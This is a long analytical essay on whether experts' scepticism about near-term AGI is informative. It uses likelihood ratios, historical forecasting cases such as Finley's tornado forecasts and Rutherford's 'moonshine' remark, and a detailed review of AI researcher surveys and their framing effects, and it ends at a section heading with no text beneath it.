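# Expert scepticism about near-term AGI: whether it has predictive value, and how to weigh it against inside-view arguments

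## The disagreement, and what predictive value means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. The heads of AI companies tend to predict that it will arrive within a few years, whereas the mainstream view, held by most of the AI researchers and forecasters who answer surveys, is that this is unlikely. Gizmodo reported that an expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects superintelligent AI a good deal later than the industry's best-known leaders promise. Some of the doubters are superforecasters, people who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions but usually no special knowledge of the subject.

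How much weight a layperson should give the mainstream view depends on its predictive value, which is how much learning that experts are sceptical should change the probability that AGI arrives by a given date. A view can have almost no predictive value even if well-informed people hold it and it turns out to be correct.

### Two arguments

One argument is that AI researchers know more about AI than laypeople do, and most of them doubt that AGI is near, so laypeople should doubt it too. This is an argument for deference, which means moving one's own probability towards that of people one thinks are better placed to judge.

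In *Disciplined iconoclasm*, Bouchard (2025) defends a version of deference that allows for expert error. Bouchard grants that the consensus is often wrong, as are stock market prices. Yet very few investors beat the market, because knowing that some prices are wrong is different from knowing which ones. Expert communities have ways of correcting themselves, and a dissenter has to improve on that process without introducing more errors than they remove. Bouchard quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* criticises some of the people who confidently expect AGI very soon for not knowing that most experts disagree, let alone why.

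Deferring to experts relies on the outside view, which means estimating an outcome from how similar cases turned out. Those cases form a reference class (here, perhaps, all the technologies that experts have doubted), and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Taking the inside view means estimating from the details and causes of the case itself, such as how fast AI systems are improving and what they still cannot do. Someone with a strong inside view that AGI is near will want to know why experts' doubts should count against it.

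The opposing argument draws on the history of technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, made it in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), and the philosopher Toby Ord made it in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. Both cite Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi, who doubted powered flight or nuclear energy shortly before a breakthrough. They argue that if people of that standing failed to foresee these breakthroughs, the doubts of AI researchers can offer little reassurance.

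Ord makes a weaker claim than Yudkowsky. In the passage from his book quoted in Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), Ord says that confident denouncements by eminent scientists do give a reason for scepticism about a technology, but not one good enough "to bet our lives against it". So Ord can accept that expert doubt lowers the probability of AGI and still want precautions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly argues that if 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, a sensible passenger treats the explosion as a serious risk. Both arguments are about how to act on a probability, whereas Yudkowsky attacks the evidence behind it, arguing that experts sound much the same whether a technology is decades away or almost finished.

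### Being right and being informative

A group of experts can nearly always be right and still tell a listener almost nothing. Suppose inventors propose 100 technologies and 10 of them arrive within ten years. Before any expert speaks, each technology has a 10% chance of arriving in that time.

A panel of experts assesses all 100 technologies. It doubts 8 of the 10 that will arrive and 85 of the 90 that will not, so 85 of its 93 doubts (91%) are correct. Yet these doubts have little predictive value, because learning that the panel doubts a technology lowers its estimated chance of arriving only from 10% to 8.6% (8 in 93).

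A sharper panel doubts only 3 of the 10 technologies that will arrive, and the same 85 of the 90 that will not. Of its 88 doubts, 85 (97%) are correct and 3 are wrong, so a doubt from this panel lowers a technology's chance of arriving from 10% to 3.4%. A third panel doubts everything.

| Panel (illustrative figures) | Doubts among the 10 that arrive | Doubts among the 90 that do not | Doubts that prove correct | Chance of arrival after a doubt | Likelihood ratio |
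|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 10 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Weak | 8 | 85 | 91% | 8.6% | 0.85 |
| Sharp | 3 | 85 | 97% | 3.4% | 0.32 |

All three panels have records that look good, but their likelihood ratios, shown in the last column, differ. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the technology is near, divided by its probability if the technology is not near. For the weak panel, this is 8/10 divided by 85/90, or 0.80/0.94, which gives 0.85. For the sharp panel, it is 0.30/0.94, or 0.32.

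The ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.85 gives 0.094, and dividing 0.094 by 1.094 converts the odds back to a probability, 8.6%. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a ratio above 1 would mean that doubt is evidence of success. The result also depends on the starting probability, so two people who agree about how informative the experts are can reach very different numbers. Someone whose inside view gives a technology a 50% chance would end at 46% after the weak panel's doubt and at 24% after the sharp panel's.

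When experts doubt nearly every technology, most of the information comes from the few they don't doubt. In the example, there are 7 technologies the weak panel doesn't doubt, and 2 of them arrive, so a lack of doubt raises the chance of arrival from 10% to 29%.

A forecaster can be well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, and still have this problem. Someone who says "10%" about each of the 100 technologies is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but has not distinguished any of the ten from the other ninety.

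Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the blanket panel to a futurist who denies every upheaval that anyone predicts. The futurist is more accurate than all his rivals, but a rock carved with "nothing ever changes or is interesting" would do equally well. Alexander's more practical worry is double counting. Suppose a rule of thumb already makes someone 99.9% sure that an invention won't change the world. He consults several experts, who all agree, and he becomes 99.999% sure. That increase is justified only if the experts were about a hundred times less likely to doubt an invention that would change the world than one that wouldn't. If they were only applying the same rule of thumb, they would have expressed doubt either way, and he should have stayed at 99.9%. Something similar may well happen with AGI. To the extent that researchers doubt it because grand claims about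 technology usually fail, a layperson who started from that same base rate would count it twice by updating on their doubt.

In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of forecasting whether conditions favoured tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

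Finley's forecasts had predictive value. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page for students of forecast verification, gives the full counts. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, a base rate of 1.8%. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, so his warning raised the chance of a tornado from 1.8% to 28%. He forecast "no tornado" on the other 2,703 occasions, and tornadoes occurred on 23 of them. He therefore gave that forecast before 45% of the tornadoes and 97% of the quiet periods, a likelihood ratio of 0.46, which lowered the chance to about 0.9%. A forecaster who always says "no tornado" gets a better score than Finley, but those forecasts provide no information because they leave the chance at 1.8% every time.

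The logician C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that captures what Finley had achieved. He imagined that some of the forecasts came from an infallible forecaster and the rest from one who guessed at random, and asked what share the infallible one would have to supply to produce the observed counts. Murphy reports that this share was 0.523 for Finley. On the same measure, the weak panel in the invented example scores 0.14, the sharp panel 0.64, and the blanket panel zero.

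### Whether doubt looks the same near and far

Yudkowsky's argument amounts to a claim about the likelihood ratio. He thinks a scientist who says that something is fifty years off is usually reporting a state of mind: "Well, I don't see how to do the thing." People are in that state both fifty years and two years before success, and those out of touch with the leading project may be in it while the machine is already running. If so, experts doubt near technologies roughly as often as distant ones. With invented numbers, if they doubt 95 of every 100 near technologies and 98 of every 100 distant ones, the ratio is 0.97, and their doubt lowers a 10% chance that a technology is near to 9.7%.

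He gives several reasons for expecting this. A breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most experts rely on their own, more ordinary knowledge. They also judge how hard a task is by today's tools, although a few years of better tools can turn machine learning researchers' hardest project into a week's work for a student. And the signs that sceptics say would change their minds, such as seeing how to build AGI, tend to appear only at the very end of its development.

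These reasons apply best to technical barriers, where nobody yet knows how to build the thing or physics may forbid it. With a financial barrier, a way to build it is known or plausible but costs more than anyone will pay. Sceptics who point to a financial barrier can put a figure on that cost, and outsiders can watch it fall.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He took this to mean that their confidence about AGI did not rest on any model of how the field would progress. The story is suggestive, but it involves only one panel, and Yudkowsky was arguing with the panel at the time. A researcher can also be vague about the next two years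 and still have good grounds for thinking that the field lacks something major that AGI requires.

Even if one fully accepts the claim, a likelihood ratio near 1 means that the experts' doubt is almost no evidence either way, so someone who began at 10% is still at about 10%. Yudkowsky notes that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was. Ridicule isn't evidence of promise either, which is the point of Sagan's line about Bozo. Anyone who thinks AGI is near needs some other reason, and Bouchard's question about whether a given dissenter can really outdo the experts applies fully to that reason.

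Some evidence counts against the strict version of the claim. 80,000 Hours compared five groups, from company leaders to superforecasters, and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years. Experts evidently do revise their views as AI improves, so today's doubt is not simply left over from 2017. How much this helps the mainstream view is less clear, because experts would shorten their estimates after each surprise whether they were tracking the distance to AGI or just reacting to news. Yudkowsky himself allowed that respectable estimates might fall to fifteen or ten years shortly before AGI arrives.

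A reader who replied to the essay offered a model in which a forecast that never changes is exactly right. Someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, and before each roll says how many more rolls to expect. Math with Bad Drawings' *A Probability Puzzle That You’ll Get Wrong* (2017) gives the standard rule that an event of probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so here the answer is 20. If *E* is the expected number of rolls, the first roll is certain, and with probability 19/20 it fails and *E* more are expected, so *E* = 1 + (19/20)*E*, and *E* = 20. Because earlier failures make no difference, a forecaster who says "twenty more" before every roll is right each time, including just before the 1 appears. He gives no warning that the 1 is coming, but nobody could, since the chance on the next roll is always 5%.

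The die example shows that good reasoning can produce famous mistakes. Every sequence of rolls ends with a forecast of twenty more rolls, followed by a 1 on the next roll. If we collect only those final forecasts, the forecaster is wrong by nineteen rolls every time, though he reasoned as well as anyone could. Likewise, the history of technology would contain remarks like Wright's, that flight was fifty years away, even if the doubters had been sensible. This partly defends the experts, but someone who has to be ready before the 1 comes up still can't tell from the forecast when to start.

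How closely AGI resembles the die depends on what kind of progress is still needed. The die has a known chance of landing on 1 that stays the same however often it is rolled, whereas research accumulates. If some of the remaining steps are visible, a good forecaster should shorten their estimate of the time left as people complete them, and keeping it fixed would mean ignoring evidence. If success depends on an insight that could come at any time, the die is a fair comparison.

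### The record that would settle it

To find the likelihood ratio for real experts, we need to know how often they doubted technologies that later arrived and how often they doubted technologies that did not. Stories about flight and nuclear energy are evidence only about the first rate. A critic could tell eight true stories of embarrassing failure about the weak panel and three about the sharp panel, but a reader with only those stories could not work out either panel's ratio. Lists of overhyped inventions that came to nothing are also incomplete, because they show doubters being right but not how the same people judged the inventions that worked.

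Aird makes this argument against Ord and Yudkowsky, while agreeing with much of what they conclude. Their cases probably came from a search for expert mistakes, or from memories of earlier searches. The evidence is therefore that people looking for such mistakes found four. Aird thinks this would be almost as likely if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. The stories therefore also have a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence about whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. They do refute the claim that experts are never wrong about such things.

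Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Aird's post, answered that hand-picked cases still tell us something if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 important technologies in history, and aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important technologies took nearly the whole world by surprise. This reasoning is sound, and it matters to anyone thinking about precautions. But it is weak evidence about predictive value, because it shows only that one of the two frequencies is at least 2% and doesn't constrain the other. In all three invented panels, the first frequency is well above 2%.

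Selection can distort an average badly even when every case in the sample is genuine. In a puzzle from Math with Bad Drawings, an ordinary die is thrown until it shows a six, which takes six throws on average. If only the runs in which every throw was even are kept, the average falls to one and a half, because a long run will almost certainly include an odd number and be dropped. Many people expect the answer to be three, as if the die had three sides. The rule for keeping runs favours short ones, much as a search for striking errors favours doubts that were quickly proved wrong.

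A usable record would therefore include the doubts that proved correct, the doubts that failed, and the technologies that experts did not doubt. Its compiler would have to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they ended. Each forecast would need a date and a clear test of success, as Finley's had. He counted a tornado forecast as correct only if the funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during the hours he had named. The luminaries' remarks about flight and fission mostly don't meet this standard. Even a small sample can be informative if the cases are chosen well. Aird says that he would take four such failures much more seriously if they had been the first four cases in a random draw.

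## Finding out what experts expect

"Experts are sceptical about AGI" gives no date or test of success, so nobody could score it the way Gilbert scored Finley's tornado forecasts. To be useful, the claim needs a group of experts, a definition, a date and a probability. For example, at the end of 2024, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2098 every occupation could be automated. These researchers will seem far more sceptical to someone who hears only the 2098 forecast than to someone who hears only the 2042 forecast.

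### The main surveys

Both dates come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as existing when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine would count even if no employer used it. It asks some randomly chosen respondents about the automation of all occupations instead.

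*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which they analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

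The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and policy researchers, alongside a group of superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held in April and May 2026. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does.

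Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran the newest and smallest poll, questioning 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

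| Who answered, and when | Event | Earlier point | 50% point | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task | 10% by 2027 | 2047 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation can be automated | 10% by 2037 | 2116 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | – | 2042 | Portfolio |
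| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | – | 2098 | Portfolio |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, supposing this happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039 | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | As for the panel experts | – | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 22% of respondents say it exists already | 2029–2031 (median respondent) | Playtech |

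Crowd forecasts now put AGI sooner too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates for questions like those on the public forecasting site Metaculus have gone from fifty years away to about five years from 2025. Language models mostly drafted this review for the RAND Corporation, and human researchers checked it. Company leaders' forecasts are at the early end. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the Forecasting Research Institute's first panel report, gives their range for human-level AI as 2026 to 2029.

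### How the figures mislead

People tend to quote the median forecast and leave out the rest of the curve. In the 2023 survey, the curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Two fair summaries are "AI researchers think it is more than twenty years off" and "AI researchers see a one in ten chance within about four years". Both are compatible with the mainstream view that near-term AGI is unlikely, because a 10% chance is still low. But a layperson who defers completely to these researchers should assign the near date a probability of 10% rather than zero.

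The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.50 gives a rough unconditional chance of 40% by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065 (the year by which the conditional chance reaches 75%), so the unconditional chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, but they show that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the panel's confidence. The forecast also depends on when the panelists would agree that AGI exists, which might be some years after a system first met the definition.

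Gizmodo illustrated the gap between experts and company leaders with another result from the panel, a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. Experts who give all that a 23% chance within about five years doubt it will happen but have not dismissed it. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the average expert gave a similar 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. One commenter there argued that this summary misreports the answers, so it would be unwise to rely on either figure.

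Experts who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI are often assumed to doubt that AGI will come soon. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question didn't include a year, so someone could agree with the 76% because they expect a new method to arrive in 2029 or because they think AGI is a century away.

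The Cybernews poll shows that some people doubt current methods but still expect AGI soon. In Playtech's figures, 52.4% of respondents thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66.0% thought that it already exists or will arrive within five years. These shares total 118.4%, so at least 18.4% of respondents must have chosen both answers. (A few may have answered carelessly, since it is odd to say that AGI exists and still needs a breakthrough.) Such people's doubt about current methods is very weak evidence about when AGI will come.

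Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, but researchers expect occupations to take much longer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey, answered by 352 researchers, in which the 50% point was 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations. In the December 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years, and Portfolio says that the organisers are unsure why it is so large. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people answering each one. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a surgeon or judge, including the trust and law surrounding the job, whereas "task" makes them think of something a computer could do.

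Whatever the cause, changing one word of the question in 2016 moved the 50% date by 77 years. The date for tasks moved by only 19 years, from 2061 to 2042, between 2016 and the end of 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. It's hard to believe that many respondents had carefully worked out their answer to either version of the question.

Smaller changes to the question also affect the answers. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate most of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast for a 50% chance doubled from 25 years to 50 when the threshold rose from 90% of tasks to 99%. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance within a fixed number of years. The second question produces later dates.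 Sarma and colleagues estimate that differences in framing can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

The published curve also depends on how analysts build it. Each respondent supplies only three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a distribution to each person's points and then combine the distributions, making judgement calls at both steps. Suppose three researchers give AGI a 60%, 10% and 5% chance of arriving by 2036. Their mean is 25% and their median is 10%. Either could be reported as "what researchers expect", but the mean obscures that two of the three think AGI is quite unlikely by then.

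### Who counts as an expert

The answer also depends on who is asked. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 both for a Greek association of AI researchers and for the hundred most cited authors in the field.

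The pooled median was 2040, the same as the median among attendees of the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, and that people who choose to work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar effect in 2018, when attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at two general AI conferences.

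AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone it can reach who has published at certain leading venues. But it has the opposite problem with staff at the leading companies. Portfolio reports that they are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at those venues. When surveys find that "most AI researchers" doubt that AGI is near, this means most of those who publish openly and responded. In December 2024, only about a tenth of those invited responded.

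Non-response doesn't necessarily make the survey results too sceptical or too credulous. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the organisers' precautions, such as paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague about the topic. In 2023 they compared those who replied with those who didn't. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to take part and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence earlier. If they had replied at the same rate as others, the survey would have found a somewhat earlier date.

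Knowing how to build AI systems may not make someone good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute about whether AI will transform society rests mostly on differing views of how technology develops over long periods. They think computer scientists have no special authority on that subject, and would like a broader idea of who counts as an expert. Their argument seems right about forecasts for 2100, but it is less persuasive about the next three years, because short-term forecasts depend a good deal on things AI researchers know about, such as what current systems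 can do and how quickly they are improving.

Superforecasters seem to answer this worry, since their expertise is in forecasting itself, but they are not uniformly more sceptical than the specialists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI progress was to speed up so much that six years' worth would take only two. Superforecasters gave this an 8% chance, against 20% from people who specialise in forecasting AI. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 round, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates for AGI than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts' median.

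### Choosing between experts who disagree

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who can't assess the technical evidence could still have good reason to trust one expert over another. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert offers, including how well they answer objections; how many other experts agree; the opinions of qualified judges, such as those who award degrees and prizes; the experts' interests and biases; and their past record.

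Prizes and positions don't help much with AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, and they disagree about how close today's systems are to human-level intelligence. Past record would be the most useful of the five, but few forecasts about AGI itself can be checked yet.

Surveys supply headcounts, and Goldman warned about these in terms close to Scott Alexander's worry about double counting. If a guru's followers would believe whatever the guru said, learning that a thousand of them agree adds nothing to hearing the guru alone. Similarly, 1,580 researchers who have read the same few essays on why scaling will or won't work provide more evidence than one researcher, but less than 1,580 who formed their views independently.

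Incentives differ between groups. Predicting that AGI will arrive early helps company leaders attract investors and staff, so they would probably say "soon" whether or not it was close. But they don't all agree. Gizmodo quoted Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, calling the hype around AGI "hypnosis". Employees at the AI companies may own shares, and people who already believe in AGI are more likely to apply for the jobs. But employees also see systems that outsiders haven't seen yet. In an interview covered in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

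Academics have less money at stake, but they have reputations to protect, and some have spent decades on methods that would matter less if scaling were enough to reach AGI. The work of people in AI safety seems more urgent if AGI is close. Superforecasters earn their standing from accurate forecasts. This is an unusually good incentive, but it works best for questions that resolve soon, and nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until long after it has stopped affecting the forecaster's career.

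Experts' opinions seem to vary with their motives and access. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI capabilities than those at AI companies. With only 25 people, this is only suggestive, and it could be because company staff know more or because they have talked each other into expecting such growth. These differences don't show which group is right, and it would be a mistake to discard the views of every expert with a motive, since they all have one.

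### The public dissent of 2026

In September 2026, several people in the AI industry publicly expressed more alarm than the surveys suggest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies would soon have "superhuman systems". *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Hinton and Bengio published a joint paper the same month with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others, so the alarm isn't confined to company staff.

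These are mostly statements about danger, so turning them into dates takes some care. Hubinger's figure implies that he sees more than a 10% chance of sufficiently powerful AI arriving within the decade, since it would have to exist before it could kill anyone. If he thought such AI had a one in three chance of causing extinction (an invented figure), he would have to put the chance of its arriving within the decade above 30%. Linear interpolation between the 2023 survey's 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 gives 28% by 2036, so his view on timing may be close to the average researcher's.

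Hubinger may also be close to the median researcher on risk. Portfolio reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey gave a 10% chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The main difference is that Hubinger's 10% is for such an outcome within a decade. Coxon and Christiano, who speak of "soon" and "the very near term", depart more clearly from the mainstream view, but neither gives a probability for AGI by a particular year.

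Such statements also don't show how common these opinions are. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom talk openly about extinction. As SMARTmania notes, Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That isn't a forecast either, since someone could take that position whether they put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10% or 60%.

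Opinion has shifted at the optimistic end as well. After OpenAI released its Astra model in September, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. The best-known public sceptics are LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Both argue that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, lack something essential. LeCun says this is a learned model of how the physical world works, while Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. These objections to the method support a late date for AGI only if the missing piece will take a long time to find.

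### Whether there is a consensus

Experts were closer to a consensus twenty years ago. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the results, which Müller and Bostrom reproduce, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never". In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible. The two polls asked different people different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to attribute so large a change to wording alone.

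The remaining majority hold widely differing views. In the panel's first report, according to Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the US in 2040, while the most cautious quarter expected 10%. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. Fisher and Severini describe the sceptics as a mixed group with little in common beyond doubting that AI will transform society as profoundly as its believers predict.

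Scepticism is therefore better described as a majority view than a consensus, if "consensus" suggests, as it does in climate science, that specialists have examined the same evidence and mostly reached the same conclusion. The larger surveys, which use demanding definitions, do show a majority. That may not hold under looser definitions, since two-thirds of the Cybernews respondents thought that AGI was already here or at most five years away. A news site's poll of 103 people can't overturn surveys of thousands, but those surveys are older, and the most recent large one closed before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

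## What past mistakes about other technologies show

The historical case against trusting the majority of surveyed experts rests largely on three remarks: Ernest Rutherford's in 1933 and Enrico Fermi's in 1939, both about nuclear energy, and Wilbur Wright's in 1901, about flight. Writers still use these stories. For example, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the Fermi story on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of AI. Rutherford spoke in public, and newspapers reported his remark within days. The other two remarks were private, and the evidence for them is what someone recalled years later.

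### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, used a new accelerator to fire protons at lithium and split its nuclei. Some newspapers promised boundless energy. Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called such hopes "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, when he opened a discussion on turning one element into another at a British Association meeting (covered by *Nature* in *Atomic Transmutation*, 1933).

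Accounts differ on how much Rutherford ruled out. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes the London *Times*, in which he calls splitting atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and then dismisses anyone who looks to atoms for power. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, give a version in which he limits his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short cable that reached New Zealand the next day, includes neither qualification.

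The qualifications matter because the narrow claim was correct. In a 1936 lecture, Rutherford explained that splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, but that only one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. Even at 20,000 electronvolts per proton, the lower of two energies he discussed, the beam would use over 100,000 times as much energy as it released. The broad claim, that nuclear power in general was a fantasy, proved wrong within about nine years, when Fermi's team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942.

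Rutherford may not have believed the broad claim himself. In the same lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce them cheaply in quantity. According to the summary in *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. Badash and colleagues found that around 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear transformations might someday matter to the nation's defence, though they can't tell whether this was more than idle talk. Toby Ord thinks that even if Jenkin is right, the public assertions of leading authorities could not be trusted. Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting*, replies that this supports distrust mainly where experts have a plausible motive for hiding what they think. That seems right, and it makes the case less useful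 as evidence about sincere doubt.

Ord adds in his main text that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, discovered the idea of the chain reaction "the very next morning". In *England 1933-1938*, a memoir drafted in 1960, Szilard dates the idea only to the autumn of 1933, when he was walking through London thinking about Rutherford's statement. His idea was that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off more. He had no evidence that any element did this. He first suspected beryllium and later investigated indium, but neither worked.

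On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element about half as heavy. The uranium nuclei were splitting, which physicists soon called fission. So even a determined believer in nuclear energy gave up within weeks of the discovery that made it possible. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the period just before a breakthrough can look much like the period decades before it.

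Aird objects that Rutherford's error is less surprising because his remark was partly self-defeating, since it provoked Szilard. One reader replied that this makes the error worse, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the very idea he was dismissing, and Aird partly conceded. Both may overrate the remark's influence. Szilard kept his idea secret, and Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission while trying to identify the products of an experiment that Fermi's group had begun in Rome. They would have discovered it without Rutherford's remark, though the remark gave Szilard a head start in seeing what fission meant.

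### What other physicists thought

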